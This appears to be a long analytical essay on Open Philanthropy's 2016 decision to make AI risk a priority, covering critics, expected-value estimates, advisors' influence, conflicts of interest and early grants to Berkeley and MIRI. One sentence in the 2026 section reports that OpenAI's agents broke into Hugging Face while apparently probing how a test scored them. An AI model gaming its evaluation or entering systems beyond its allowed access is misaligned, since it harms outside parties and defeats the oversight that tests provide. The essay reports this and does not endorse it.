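His worry about alienating researchers was reasonable. Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer involved in effective altruism, spent most of July 2017 investigating AI risk for himself. He wrote in *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017) that many AI researchers disliked MIRI's work and Musk's recent comments so much that he feared a lasting split between the two groups.

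Yudkowsky later made the opposite complaint, that Open Philanthropy had been too calm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs*, he compared it to a well-dressed passenger on a sinking ship. Others shout for everyone to get to the lifeboats, while this passenger announces a 10 percent chance that the ship will sink within a week. A defender in the same discussion called the comparison unfair, because Open Philanthropy was also among those doing most to prepare for the ship to sink early.

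Karnofsky's list of possible harms did not include the danger that talking about how powerful AI might become could encourage people to build it sooner. Another participant recalled a private talk in 2018 at which people close to Open Philanthropy asked the audience, for this reason, to keep secret their forecasts that powerful AI would arrive soon. They feared that others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

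### Would early work transfer?

Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought it was too early for useful work on the risks. *Conversation with Michael Littman* (2017) reports that he told Kaufman that machines as intelligent as people were still many breakthroughs away. He had also found deep learning more fragile than he expected, since systems often worked only if researchers set them up in just the right way. He was glad people were studying how to specify what we want from a machine, and worked on it himself. But he didn't think this would make a future superintelligence safer, because nobody knew what one would look like.

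Kaufman thought most machine learning researchers agreed with Littman. This is consistent with what Karnofsky heard in his 25 conversations, because a researcher can support safety research for its immediate uses and still doubt that it will help with superintelligence.

*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks et al., 2016), a report from Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on AI, also presented AI as less of a risk than Karnofsky did, finding no cause for concern that it was an imminent threat to humanity. That finding was compatible with Karnofsky's view that the risks did not apply to the systems of 2016, but he and the report differed on whether to start preparing anyway.

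Other sceptics compared worrying about AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The interviewer on a Future of Life Institute podcast (2016) answered that overpopulation is a real problem, and asked why people wouldn't solve it now if they could. This assumes that a solution is possible now, which Littman doubted in the case of AI.

Karnofsky's better answer was that early work doesn't need to be useful in every future. Suppose it has a 50 percent chance of being relevant if transformative AI arrives within 20 years, and a 5 percent chance if it takes longer. With a 10 percent chance of early arrival, the overall chance that the work is relevant is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 9.5 percent. That is close to the odds Karnofsky accepted in hits-based giving, and more than half of it comes from the scenario that leaves the least time to prepare. Littman would presumably have put all three assumed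 probabilities much lower.

MIRI, which had long preferred more abstract research, also began to allow for the possibility that future AI might share many qualities with existing machine learning systems. *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, a MIRI talk at a 2016 effective altruism conference, described a new project based on that idea.

Even if early work transfers, later researchers might be able to do it faster. Kaufman first guessed that the disagreement was mainly about how soon systems like those of 2017 could reach human-level intelligence. In *Technical Distance to AGI* (2017), he suggested that most people he had spoken to would consider safety work very important if the chance of this within ten years was 10 percent, but not if it was below 1 percent. A week later, in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017), he wrote that his guess about the main disagreement had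 been wrong.

In *Conversation with an AI Researcher*, Kaufman described the view that neglected research will catch up by itself once better hardware makes it easier. Amodei disagreed. He said people would tend to underinvest in safety and transparency because the subjects were difficult and their benefits were more long-term. He also said there were far more promising ideas than researchers, so many good ones would go unexplored. If he was right, a donor could speed up safety research by paying people to work on it.

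Kaufman remained undecided about whether AI risk deserved high priority. He leaned towards thinking researchers could do the work more efficiently later, and he thought its main value for now was in building the field. He therefore favoured slow, steady growth. His view supports Karnofsky's plan to train more people, but gives less reason to hurry.

### Was it a good use of staff time?

Karnofsky's claim about staff time was the hardest to check. Open Philanthropy was shorter of staff than of money, so a cause that needed a lot of work before it could absorb grants put a particular strain on it. He hoped that a year of intensive work would make excellent grants easier to find later. But he didn't publish an estimate of what the same people could have achieved in biosecurity or criminal justice, where there was already more to fund.

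Karnofsky couldn't make up for this just by pointing to the stakes. *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), a talk at another effective altruism conference, accepted that AI would probably be one of the most transformative technologies, but argued that people should work on it only if they also had reason to think they could affect the outcome. Karnofsky had some such reasons, including the shortage of researchers and the list of problems they could study. These were good reasons to fund the cause, but weaker reasons to give it more senior attention than any other.

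The best argument for acting quickly was that research fields grow slowly. If training researchers and building institutions takes ten years, then 20 years is not very long, and a funder who waits until the danger is obvious may have nobody to fund. Karnofsky called a 20-year window "urgent" for this reason. But waiting a year would still have left 19 years, and he did not explain what Open Philanthropy would lose by assigning a smaller team to the cause at first.

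### How the premises look in 2026

Karnofsky was right that some early work would transfer to later systems. In 2017 Kaufman gave the example of systems that learn their goals from people instead of following a formula written by a programmer. Companies later used this method to train chatbots. It also made the chatbots more useful and easier to sell, so it may have sped up AI as well as making it safer. Reward hacking also became a practical problem. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how a test scored them.

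Littman's prediction that progress would require deep conceptual breakthroughs now looks weaker because developers have come much further with deep learning than he expected. His broader point still has supporters. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* compares planning for AI far more advanced than today's to planning for the distant future at the start of the Industrial Revolution. It also warns that drastic measures to control superintelligence could make things much worse if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology.

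Karnofsky later became more worried than he had been in 2016, when he thought a catastrophic accident was not very likely. By late 2022, according to a quotation in the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, he had little sympathy for anyone who put the chance of an AI takeover below 10 percent or above 90 percent. If he was right to become more worried, the cause was even more important than he had claimed in 2016. It is less neglected now, because AI companies and outside groups such as METR test models for dangerous behaviour. None of this shows whether Karnofsky and Beckstead spent their time well in 2016, since nobody knows what they would have found if they had studied pandemics that year instead.

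## Was the 2016 decision a Pascalian bet?

Karnofsky published a numerical estimate of the chance that transformative AI would come soon, but not of the chance that it would cause a catastrophe or of how far Open Philanthropy's money could reduce that chance. Critics of AI risk giving had already complained that its supporters make up for such missing estimates by inventing a small probability and multiplying it by so many future lives that AI beats every other cause. If Open Philanthropy had reasoned this way, the priority would be a case of Pascal's mugging, the puzzle Karnofsky had tried to answer in 2011.

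### The charge

Dylan Matthews, then a journalist at Vox, made this complaint in August 2015, nine months before Karnofsky published his case. In *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity*, he reported that several people at an effective altruism conference on Google's Mountain View campus had called global poverty a "rounding error" compared with preventing an AI catastrophe.

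The numbers came from Bostrom, who estimated that 10^52 people could live in the future if humanity learns to travel between solar systems and to emulate human brains in computers. He claimed that even if this estimate has only a 1 percent chance of being right, cutting the risk of extinction by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives. Matthews's article cites this claim, and Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) quotes the article at length.

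Multiplying 10^52 × 0.01 × 10^−20 gives 10^30 lives. Bostrom's stated result, a hundred billion times a billion, is only 10^20, so his premises give a figure ten billion times larger than his. The slip makes no difference to his conclusion, which illustrates what is wrong with the argument: its advice hardly depends on the facts if an error that large doesn't change it.

Matthews thought nobody could tell whether a $1,000 gift to MIRI would cut the risk by 10^−17, which would save 10^35 lives on average, or by 10^−66, which would save a minute fraction of one life. He also imagined a wizard who offers to prevent human extinction with a spell that costs $10. By the conference-goers' reasoning, anyone who gives the wizard the slightest chance of telling the truth should pay him. A blogger repeated this passage in *My expected value is bigger than yours (from Vox)* (2021), after coming across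 the article again while reading Open Philanthropy's website.

Matthews was criticising MIRI's supporters, not Open Philanthropy. But his criticism applies to any funder that has evidence about AI and hardly any evidence about what its own grants will achieve.

### Did Matthews add too many zeroes?

Scott Alexander, who wrote Slate Star Codex, replied that 10^−66 is too small a probability for anything a charity might do. To illustrate this, he imagined a researcher who is about to switch on a dangerous AI when, in the same second, a tornado carries him off, a meteorite hits him and terrorists blow him up. The next presidential election, between Trump and Sanders, also ends in a perfect tie, and the researcher wins the lottery twice in a row. Alexander put the chance of all this at about 10^−65, so Matthews's figure implied that a donation was even less likely to work. Alexander added that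 people worried about AI seldom relied on the argument Matthews was attacking.

This answer works if the number is the chance that a donation helps. But a donation can also do harm, and a donor needs to know the difference between the two chances. If a gift has a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and almost the same chance of causing one, its net benefit can be arbitrarily close to zero even though each chance is still about one in a billion.

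Ryan Carey replied differently in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk*. Matthews had asked whether human-level AI was possible, whether intelligence alone would give a machine power over people, and whether AI might work as a tool. Carey thought these questions were reasons to be unsure about the danger, but came nowhere near showing that the chance of doing useful work was below one in a hundred, let alone one in a quadrillion.

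In the comments, someone who had attended the conference confirmed that people there used the argument from tiny probabilities. Another reader asked for evidence that human-level AI would probably lead to something far more powerful, that this would be bad for humanity, and that people had a credible chance of changing the outcome. The reader had seen good arguments for the second point but much weaker ones for the other two. Carey replied that the chance of AI becoming that powerful could not be below 1 percent. He admitted that showing people could change the outcome was "harder". Researchers had produced some interesting theory, raised millions of dollars and met officials in Britain and Germany, but he conceded that none of this yet showed how to make AI safe.

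### Karnofsky's answer

Karnofsky raised the objection himself in May 2016, and he still rejected arguments that relied on tiny probabilities. He wrote that failing to prove a probability is very low is not enough to show that it is reasonably high. He argued that his 10 percent figure was different because it came from a long investigation.

He and his colleagues had explored nearly every angle they could find, and what they learned, for instance from his advisors, could have lowered his estimate. He thought the estimate was very unlikely to fall below 10 percent without at least another six to twelve months of work.

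He also believed that 10 percent was large enough for him to tell apart from other probabilities. He illustrated this with the two forecasts he gave 5 percent or less, on stem-cell meat and on a drug that would work against many cancers about as well as Gleevec works against one form of leukaemia. He thought that without his investigation, both might have looked about as likely as transformative AI.

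These comparisons are a reasonable answer to the charge of Pascalian thinking. The people Matthews met did not need to distinguish 10 percent from 5 percent, because with 10^52 lives at stake either was high enough to make their case. The size of the probability did matter to Karnofsky, who would have given AI a lower priority if it had been negligible.

But the investigation and both comparisons concern when somebody will invent something, so they don't help estimate the chance that a grant will prevent a disaster. Someone replying to Carey's post suggested estimating that chance by starting from other cases in which people had tried to make a technology safer. Karnofsky published no such comparison alongside his case for AI.

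### Three probabilities

The argument depends on three separate probabilities:

1. Transformative AI arrives within 20 years.
2. If it does, it leads to a catastrophe unless the donor acts.
3. If a catastrophe would otherwise happen, the donor's money prevents it.

Karnofsky gave a figure only for the first. On the second, he reported that the people he talked to disagreed widely about the risk of accidents. On the third, he wrote that work on such a distant technology "could easily be futile".

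The following example is only an illustration, because nobody at Open Philanthropy published the second and third numbers. Suppose the chance of transformative AI is 10 percent, the chance that it then leads to catastrophe is 10 percent, and the donor's money prevents one in a thousand of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen:

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.001 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Suppose also that the catastrophe would kill everyone alive, about eight billion people, and that the donor spends $11 million, roughly what Open Philanthropy recommended for AI in 2016.

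| Assumptions | Chance of preventing the catastrophe | Living people saved, on average | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| One factor ten times larger | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 | $14 |
| As above | 1 in 100,000 | 80,000 | $138 |
| One factor ten times smaller | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 | $1,375 |
| Two factors ten times smaller | 1 in 10 million | 800 | $13,750 |
| All three ten times smaller | 1 in 100 million | 80 | $137,500 |

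Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving describes a safe grant, also imaginary, that prevents 500 deaths for $1 million, or one for every $2,000. The AI grant would still be better than this if one of its factors were ten times too high, but not if two were.

An error of a given size has the same effect on the result whichever factor it's in, but some factors could be off by much more than others. The first can't be more than ten times too low, because no probability exceeds 100 percent. Karnofsky was highly confident that a full investigation would put it at 1 percent or more, so he didn't think it was more than ten times too high either. The third might be a thousand times too high, or the grant might do more harm than good. If the first two are right, the grant must prevent at least one in about 14,500 of the catastrophes that would otherwise happen in order to match the $2,000 standard.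 Nothing Karnofsky published shows whether $11 million could do that.

The third factor depends on how much all the work on AI risk achieves and on how much of that work one donor makes possible. The donor's share was easier to judge. In 2015 Karnofsky and his colleagues reported that MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute each had a budget of about $1 million a year, so a donor with $11 million could expect to account for a large share of the work. If a donor accounts for a tenth of it, the illustration requires the whole field to prevent one catastrophe in a hundred. That figure is still a guess, but it is easier to believe than one that nobody has broken down.

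### Small chances that people accept

A probability of 1 in 100,000 is not strange in itself. Carey quoted Wiblin's estimate that a volunteer on an American presidential campaign has between a 1 in 100,000 and a 1 in 10 million chance of changing who wins. Wiblin had heard people doubt that the candidates differed enough or that one volunteer mattered enough, but he had never heard anyone reject campaigning simply because it combined a low probability with a high payoff. The AI grant in the illustration has a 1 in 100,000 chance, which is a hundred times higher than the 1 in 10 million Beckstead had given for one vote in a swing state.

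The comparison with voting shows that Matthews can't dismiss AI giving merely because its chance of success is small. However, an election analyst can estimate the chance that one vote matters from the number of voters, the polls and the margins in many past elections, while there are no past AI catastrophes to estimate from. A voter also knows which candidate the vote will help. Karnofsky warned that in AI "it would be easy to do harm while trying to do good", so a donor can't be sure that a donation will help.

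### Present and future lives

The illustration counts only people alive now, so a donor could accept the case for prioritizing AI risk without caring about the distant future. In the Global Priorities Institute's *Risks and Opportunities from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers at Oxford similarly described their work on AI as complementary to their work on longtermism "but not reliant on it". Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a leading moral priority.

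Carey also argued that future people would matter a great deal even if each counted for much less than someone alive today. If each of the next dozen generations is as large as the present one and counts for a tenth as much, together they count for 1.2 times as much as everyone alive now. Including them makes the grant in the illustration 2.2 times as valuable, so it would need to prevent only about one in 32,000 catastrophes to match the $2,000 standard. A donor would still have to judge whether the grant could achieve that much.

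If 10^52 future lives were at stake, almost any probability above zero would be enough to justify working on AI risk. Karnofsky did not use a figure like that in either of his May 2016 posts. Although Open Philanthropy cared about the long-term course of civilisation, he argued only that AI's stakes could justify working on it even with a 10 percent chance of its mattering within 20 years, a far more modest claim than Bostrom's.

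### What the 2011 adjustment would do

In 2011 Karnofsky had argued that donors should adjust a crude estimate towards what they would expect from an ordinary grant. If an ordinary grant is as good as the safe one that saves a life for $2,000, and its value is set at 1, the AI grant in the illustration has an estimated value of about 14.5.

Since grants can differ by large factors, it makes sense to use the logarithmic version of the formula. Suppose that one standard deviation in the value of ordinary grants is a factor of ten. Suppose also that the typical error is a factor of two in the first probability, ten in the second and 1,000 in the third. If the errors are independent, their logarithms (to base ten) combine like this:

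√(0.3² + 1² + 3²) ≈ 3.18, or a factor of about 1,500

With an error this large, the adjusted median value falls from 14.5 to about 1.27. The adjustment wouldn't rule AI out, but it would make the grant look only slightly better than an ordinary one. That is a weak reason to give the cause more senior staff time than any other. The mean stays at about 14, the same as for a grant the donor knows nothing about.

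By the same formula, Karnofsky's investigation could achieve little by itself. Suppose his work on timelines cut the error in the first probability from a factor of ten to a factor of two. Before that work, the combined error would have been a factor of about 2,070 and the adjusted value 1.25, so the work would have raised the adjusted value by only 0.02. Reducing the error in the third probability from a factor of 1,000 to a factor of 100 would have raised it to about 1.55.

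By 2016, Karnofsky no longer chose causes by this formula. It was sensible for him to spend time on a cause he couldn't yet measure, because his staff could learn more about it and planned to review their progress after about a year. By contrast, someone who pays Pascal's mugger learns nothing and can't get the money back. However, Open Philanthropy would learn more from a year of grants about which researchers were good than about whether their work made a catastrophe less likely.

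### What is left of the charge

The charge is weak against Karnofsky's forecast that AI might soon transform the world. He had investigated the question, said what would change his mind, and settled on a probability too large to be Pascalian. Matthews (2026) has since conceded much of this, writing in *The AI people have been right a lot* that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong to dismiss AI. He had assumed that if AI was going to matter so much, mainstream scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He had also distrusted any argument that required several leaps of imagination. He now works for Coefficient Giving, so he has a professional reason to think well of its early bet, but his account of his mistake is specific and believable.

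The charge is stronger against the claim that Open Philanthropy's money would make a catastrophe less likely. Matthews doesn't return to his old question of how anyone could know what a donation to prevent an AI catastrophe achieves. He comes closest when he praises the careers of people he met at the 2015 conference. He credits Olah, for example, with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks work inside. Olah's career is good evidence that someone who started early could build a useful field, but nobody has measured how much the field has reduced the risk of a catastrophe, or how much of the credit belongs to donors.

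## Who were the early staff and technical advisors, and how far did the decision rest on them?

Karnofsky answered the charge of Pascalian thinking by pointing to his long investigation of AI timelines, but he couldn't judge the technical evidence alone. He had a degree in social studies and had worked at the investment firm Bridgewater before founding GiveWell, according to the encyclopedia entry *Holden Karnofsky*. For technical questions, he relied mainly on a few friends who were young AI researchers. Open Philanthropy would probably have worked on AI without them, but it might not have made it a major priority.

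### The staff

Most of the staff who worked on AI with Karnofsky came from organisations that already considered it dangerous. Karnofsky told readers in May 2016 that Dewey had worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and the Future of Life Institute and had been a research associate at MIRI. In the first half of 2015, he helped the Future of Life Institute run the grant competition that Open Philanthropy joined. Open Philanthropy then paid him to survey the field and later made him its program officer for AI. He had left by 2022, when Open Philanthropy recommended $175,000 for his own work, including a website on why AI poses a global risk (*Daniel Dewey AI Alignment Projects 2022*, 2022).

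Muehlhauser came to GiveWell directly from running MIRI. He started on 1 June 2015, as he had announced in *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director* (Muehlhauser, 2015). In MIRI's *June 2015 Newsletter* (Muehlhauser, 2015), he promised to keep supporting MIRI "both financially and as a close advisor". He therefore had a strong attachment to one side of the debate when he reviewed the evidence on AI timelines for Open Philanthropy, but his reviews were cautious. He later led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance and policy.

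Beckstead, a philosopher from the Future of Humanity Institute, joined in 2014. He worked on AI with Karnofsky in 2016. According to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*, he also investigated a $3.75 million grant to MIRI in October 2017. He now runs the Secure AI Project, which promotes policies against severe harm from AI. Lempel, the program officer for global catastrophic risks, handled Open Philanthropy's side of the 2015 competition and had left that post by April 2017.

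Cotra's forecasts came four years after the decision. She later became a senior program officer for AI risk and ran a $25 million programme to fund tests of what AI agents can do, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Ajeya Cotra*.

Hiring from these organisations made sense because hardly anyone else had studied the subject. But people who had already chosen to work on AI risk were unlikely to tell Karnofsky it was a poor cause.

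### The advisors

In May 2016 Karnofsky named Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt as the technical advisors he had talked to most about AI timelines, and described them as close friends he had met through GiveWell and effective altruism. Christiano was also an advisor by June, when the four published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* with two other researchers.

| Advisor | Workplace in June 2016 | Part in Open Philanthropy's AI work | Later career |
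|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Google | Reviewed proposals in the 2015 grant competition; helped list the core open problems of AI | Moved to OpenAI, then co-founded Anthropic and became its chief executive |
| Chris Olah | Google | Helped list the core open problems | Co-founded Anthropic |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Stanford University | Attended the Puerto Rico conference for Open Philanthropy; helped list the core open problems | Became a professor at Berkeley |
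| Paul Christiano | University of California, Berkeley | Proposed an approach to AI safety that Karnofsky thought worth pursuing | Moved to OpenAI, then founded the Alignment Research Center |

Shulman influenced Karnofsky too, but Karnofsky did not name him among the technical advisors.

The advisors had not simply taken their views from MIRI. In 2011 Amodei told Tallinn that there might be no bomb to defuse, and in 2013 he and Steinhardt thought MIRI was following a bad strategy. Their later support for work on AI risk is therefore more persuasive than support from people who had always believed in it. But they had also discussed the subject with Karnofsky for years, so he and they had probably shaped one another's opinions.

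### Why Karnofsky trusted a few friends

In Open Philanthropy's essay on hits-based giving, Karnofsky wrote that the best grants often looked unattractive to anyone without unusual knowledge of the field, so a funder had to acquire that knowledge or build a "high-trust relationship" with someone who had it. He questioned program officers closely on whatever seemed most doubtful, without asking them to explain all their thinking. He planned to question them less as he came to trust them.

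He looked for people who had similar values to his and had thought about a subject for longer than he had, at least as intelligently. In Open Philanthropy's longer document on how his views had changed, he called finding such people a huge time-saver. On AI he also needed people who knew the latest research, could estimate probabilities, and would spend months on speculative work that was unlikely to help their careers, which ruled out nearly everyone who thought the question was a waste of time.

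Karnofsky admitted that Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were fairly junior and "do not constitute a representative sample of researchers", and that relying on them was risky. But he said he could have very detailed discussions with them, and he considered all three to be at the cutting edge of their field. Other researchers might have been having similar discussions, but he had no access to those. He saw no reason to ignore what he had learned just because it came from friends.

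He could follow the advisors' reasoning, but he had trouble testing it. When he told them which human abilities he thought machines would find hardest, he generally found his ideas were far behind theirs. For example, he understood from them that a system with a good model of a problem and a way to judge solutions can come up with creative ideas without much further difficulty, though creativity might seem mysterious to an outsider. A generalist can learn a lot from such conversations and can notice when an expert contradicts himself, but it is much harder for him to know whether another expert would have given a different, equally convincing answer.

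Whether he was right to trust his advisors more than a survey depends partly on how similar their mistakes were. If n people make errors of about the same size, and r is the correlation between any two people's errors, their average is as reliable as that of this many people who err independently:

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Six researchers worked on the list of core open problems, and 29 answered the survey that Karnofsky considered the best available. Suppose the correlation between researchers' errors, r, is 0.5 for the six, because they knew one another and were excited about the same methods, and 0.1 for the 29. The six are then worth about 1.7 independent opinions and the 29 about 7.6. Karnofsky's preference for the six still makes sense if they had thought so much harder that each one's typical error was less than half a survey respondent's.

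These correlations are guesses, but if the correlation was high, consulting more friends would have added almost nothing. At r = 0.5, the opinions of even a thousand friends are worth slightly less than two independent opinions.

### What the advisors influenced

The 2015 competition provides the most precise evidence of an advisor's influence. Amodei joined the review panel and argued for 11 proposals to advance to the second round. Ten did, and four of those were among the 37 projects that received grants. Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) says the ten probably would not have reached the second round without him. He didn't control the outcome, since the panel rejected at least four of the ten. Staff took the four grants as a sign that he had been useful, but the grants show only that other reviewers liked the proposals. They don't show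 whether the research made AI safer.

The same money helped pay for a workshop that Steinhardt ran at a major machine learning conference in 2016. Staff thought the workshop had helped the field grow, and disclosed that Steinhardt was an advisor. The main assessors, Dewey and Lempel, had also worked on the programme they were judging. Lempel thought the results were worth the money, but was less sure they were worth the substantial time he had put in.

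Christiano influenced which research looked promising. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, praised a joint project by OpenAI and DeepMind in which an AI system learned from people's ratings of its behaviour. He said that much of this research was related to Christiano's ideas, and that he was personally very optimistic about them.

The advisors also influenced Open Philanthropy's view of AI companies. When it recommended $30 million for OpenAI in March 2017, it wanted a close relationship with a laboratory that employed top researchers and was trying to build transformative AI. Staff thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best, "based in large part on the views of our technical advisors", according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017). Amodei and Christiano worked at OpenAI by then, so they knew the company well but also had an interest in the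 outcome. Staff also talked to other AI laboratories and safety organisations beforehand.

The advisors influenced the 2016 decision most through the ten percent forecast, which was based mainly on their views. Karnofsky would have given AI a lower priority without that forecast, so he might have moved AI down his list if the advisors had thought the probability was lower.

Open Philanthropy's staff already ranked AI just below biosecurity in early 2015, after the Puerto Rico conference, so the technical advisors were not the reason it took up the cause. But that ranking relied partly on what Steinhardt had heard at the conference.

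### The echo chamber

Karnofsky worried that his closest advisors and the effective altruism movement were reinforcing his belief in the cause. He had close personal ties to these advisors. By September 2016 he had disclosed that he shared a house with Beckstead. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano lived in Karnofsky's house too, and that he was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. It did not say when the two men had moved in or when the relationship had begun, so the disclosure doesn't show how close the group was at the time of the decision, ten months earlier.

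The essay *Effective altruism is self-recommending* compares the movement to a three-year-old girl whose parents made her a sticker chart to reward good behaviour. One morning they found her filling it with stickers herself. The comparison is unkind, but it fits the circular part of Karnofsky's reasoning, in which he trusted the movement more because it had noticed AI risk early.

Karnofsky had published a reply to such criticism in April 2016, shortly before he announced the priority. He argued that people who see an opportunity most others miss will often know one another, and that if a few grants do most of the good, a funder who refuses to listen to friends may miss the best grants. He accepted that outsiders would often think Open Philanthropy was relying on "self-reinforcing intellectual bubbles", and that they might be right.

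This is a good argument for letting friends give advice, but it doesn't settle how much weight their advice should get. A group of friends who have all made the same mistake will also find few outsiders who agree with them.

To reduce the risk, Karnofsky promised that staff would tell decision-makers about relevant relationships, look for the best counterarguments, and consider how those relationships might distort their judgement. They would also try to understand the most important issues for themselves and get advice from colleagues without such relationships.

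Open Philanthropy's main effort to hear views on AI from outside its circle was its 25 conversations with researchers it didn't know well. But staff usually reached leading researchers through a friend or a friend of a friend, and the conversations were often short, whereas the advisors had months to make their case.

The other safeguards were weaker. Disclosing a friendship to the decision-maker does little when the friendship is his own. In 2014 Open Philanthropy had published Berger's doubts about AI alongside Karnofsky's enthusiasm, but Karnofsky's 2016 posts contain no similar dissent from a colleague. He wrote only that his views were fairly representative of other staff working on the cause. Dewey and Beckstead had both come from organisations concerned about AI, so their agreement did little to test his views.

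In August 2017 Open Philanthropy generally stopped publishing disclosures of these relationships and removed most of its earlier ones. Its *Relationship Disclosure Policy* explained that some disclosures had seemed to invade the privacy of staff and grantees unnecessarily. Open Philanthropy also edited Karnofsky's essay on hits-based giving to match the new practice. Staff still had to report relevant relationships internally before anyone approved a grant.

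Under later, more detailed rules, Open Philanthropy asked the staff who investigated grants to list close friends, relatives, partners and former employers where these might overlap with their grantmaking, and to update the list at least once a year. The legal team then decided which conflicts required action. Such rules can make internal decisions fairer, but they don't help an outsider judge how far a shared circle of friends affected the choice of AI.

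### After Anthropic

Some later critics of Open Philanthropy have viewed these ties with more suspicion. They point out that Dario and Daniela Amodei became vice-presidents at OpenAI after the $30 million grant, then left to help found Anthropic with early money from investors including Moskovitz. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025.

These facts are a good reason to examine Open Philanthropy's later decisions about AI companies, but they are weak evidence about its motives in 2016. When Karnofsky announced the priority, OpenAI was still a non-profit and Anthropic wouldn't be founded for another five years. The promotions came after the grant, but that doesn't show the grant caused them. The 2016 evidence supports a narrower criticism, that Karnofsky gave a lot of weight to a small group of friends whose reasoning outsiders couldn't fully check.

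Supporters can misuse hindsight too. The later careers of Amodei and Olah suggest that Karnofsky was right to consider them exceptional researchers, but success at building AI doesn't show that someone judged its dangers correctly. The judgement of less famous advisors also mattered. Karnofsky's post doesn't name the other three researchers who worked on the list of core open problems, so readers can't check how well their judgement has held up.

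## What did Open Philanthropy do with the decision in 2016 and 2017?

Open Philanthropy recommended about $51 million in grants on AI risk in 2016 and 2017, and did most of what Karnofsky had planned in May 2016. He had expected to look for four main kinds of grant: support for groups already working on the risks, research on technical problems, independent analysis of strategy and policy, and programmes to train more people. By the end of 2017 his staff had funded two existing groups, MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute, and academic research in Berkeley, Montreal and Stanford. They made less progress on policy. The Future of Humanity Institute studied strategy, but Karnofsky named no grant specifically for policy analysis in his review of the two years' AI work. The main training programme did not make its first awards until 2018.

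### A centre at Berkeley

On 29 August 2016 the Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016) announced a five-year grant of $5,555,550 to launch at the University of California, Berkeley. The grant was about half of what Open Philanthropy recommended for AI that year. Stuart Russell led the centre, with colleagues from Berkeley, Cornell and Michigan. According to Open Philanthropy, the researchers might study how a machine could work out from text and video what people value, how to give it a goal that depends on a vague word such as "health", and how to allow for inconsistency in human values.

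Open Philanthropy's staff were studying how philanthropists had built new research fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included funding academic centres. They hoped a centre at a major university would make it easier for researchers to learn about AI safety, give those already interested more time to work on it, and establish the subject as a normal part of AI research. They also wanted to support Russell, because they knew of no comparably senior mainstream academic as focused on the risks that worried them most.

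Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5–2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant was about $1.1 million a year. He had roughly $2.1 million from other funders, but most of it was already earmarked, and $1.5 million was spread over ten years. He had also applied for a much larger government grant, but competition was strong and the decision was months away, so Open Philanthropy didn't wait for it. Staff understood that he would not announce a centre without substantial new money, and they knew of nobody else likely to provide it soon. Without their grant, the centre would probably have started later or not at all. Detailed talks about the centre began only after Karnofsky had made AI a priority, so it is one of the clearest results of that decision.

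Staff recorded a forecast with the grant, giving a 50 percent chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisors would think it had a reasonably good reputation. The grant covered only about half of that spending, so the centre would have to raise the rest elsewhere. The forecast was a useful test of whether the centre would grow, but it did not measure whether the centre's research would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy later renewed the grant, with about $12 million over another five years.

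Open Philanthropy also began funding PhD students. In May 2018, it chose seven machine learning researchers from more than 180 applicants and recommended about $1,245,000 to support their PhDs over five years, or roughly $178,000 each, according to its *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*. Dewey, who ran the selection, wasn't sure that growing the field was the right strategy, but thought it at least gave Open Philanthropy "something to measure and track". Growth in the number of researchers is easier to measure than the risk they prevent, so a funder who tracks it could wrongly conclude that the risk has fallen.

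### Twelve reviewers for MIRI

Open Philanthropy examined MIRI's research far more thoroughly than the Berkeley centre's, but gave MIRI less than a tenth as much money. On 6 September 2016 MIRI (2016) announced that Open Philanthropy had given it $500,000 for the coming year, its largest grant so far. On the same day, Karnofsky published his account of how he had come to worry about AI.

Open Philanthropy had trouble judging MIRI's research because few people had the right background. Staff asked MIRI for five noteworthy results from the previous 18 months, preferably by newer researchers, because they wanted to know what another new hire might achieve. Four of the results were about *logical uncertainty*, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that are too hard to check. For example, someone who has seen many digits of π should think a distant digit is as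 likely to be 3 as 5, even though that digit is already fixed. The other result was about *reflective reasoning*, or how a computer system can reason reliably about programs like itself. A system that rewrote its own code might need this to check the new version, but Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about itself.

Beckstead led the investigation. He asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to judge how well argued, new, difficult and significant the results were. He asked Amodei, Christiano, Olah and Steinhardt how far the results advanced MIRI's own plans and whether more work like this would reduce AI risk. Two of these four advisors and one or two outsiders read each paper. The last result, on "logical induction", was still confidential, so only Dewey and Christiano reviewed it. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research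 agenda, and the staff and advisors then met for a day to compare their impressions.

Most of the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. The main exception was the paper on reflective reasoning, whose outside reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have produced it. After talking to the advisors, staff compared the total output to what a bright graduate student might do in one to three years without supervision. The advisors generally didn't think solving MIRI's research problems was crucial, though Christiano, who had thought about such questions the longest, tended to be the most favourable. The advisors strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. This was a serious weakness, since Karnofsky had given AI such a high priority largely because of that possibility.

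### What MIRI had predicted

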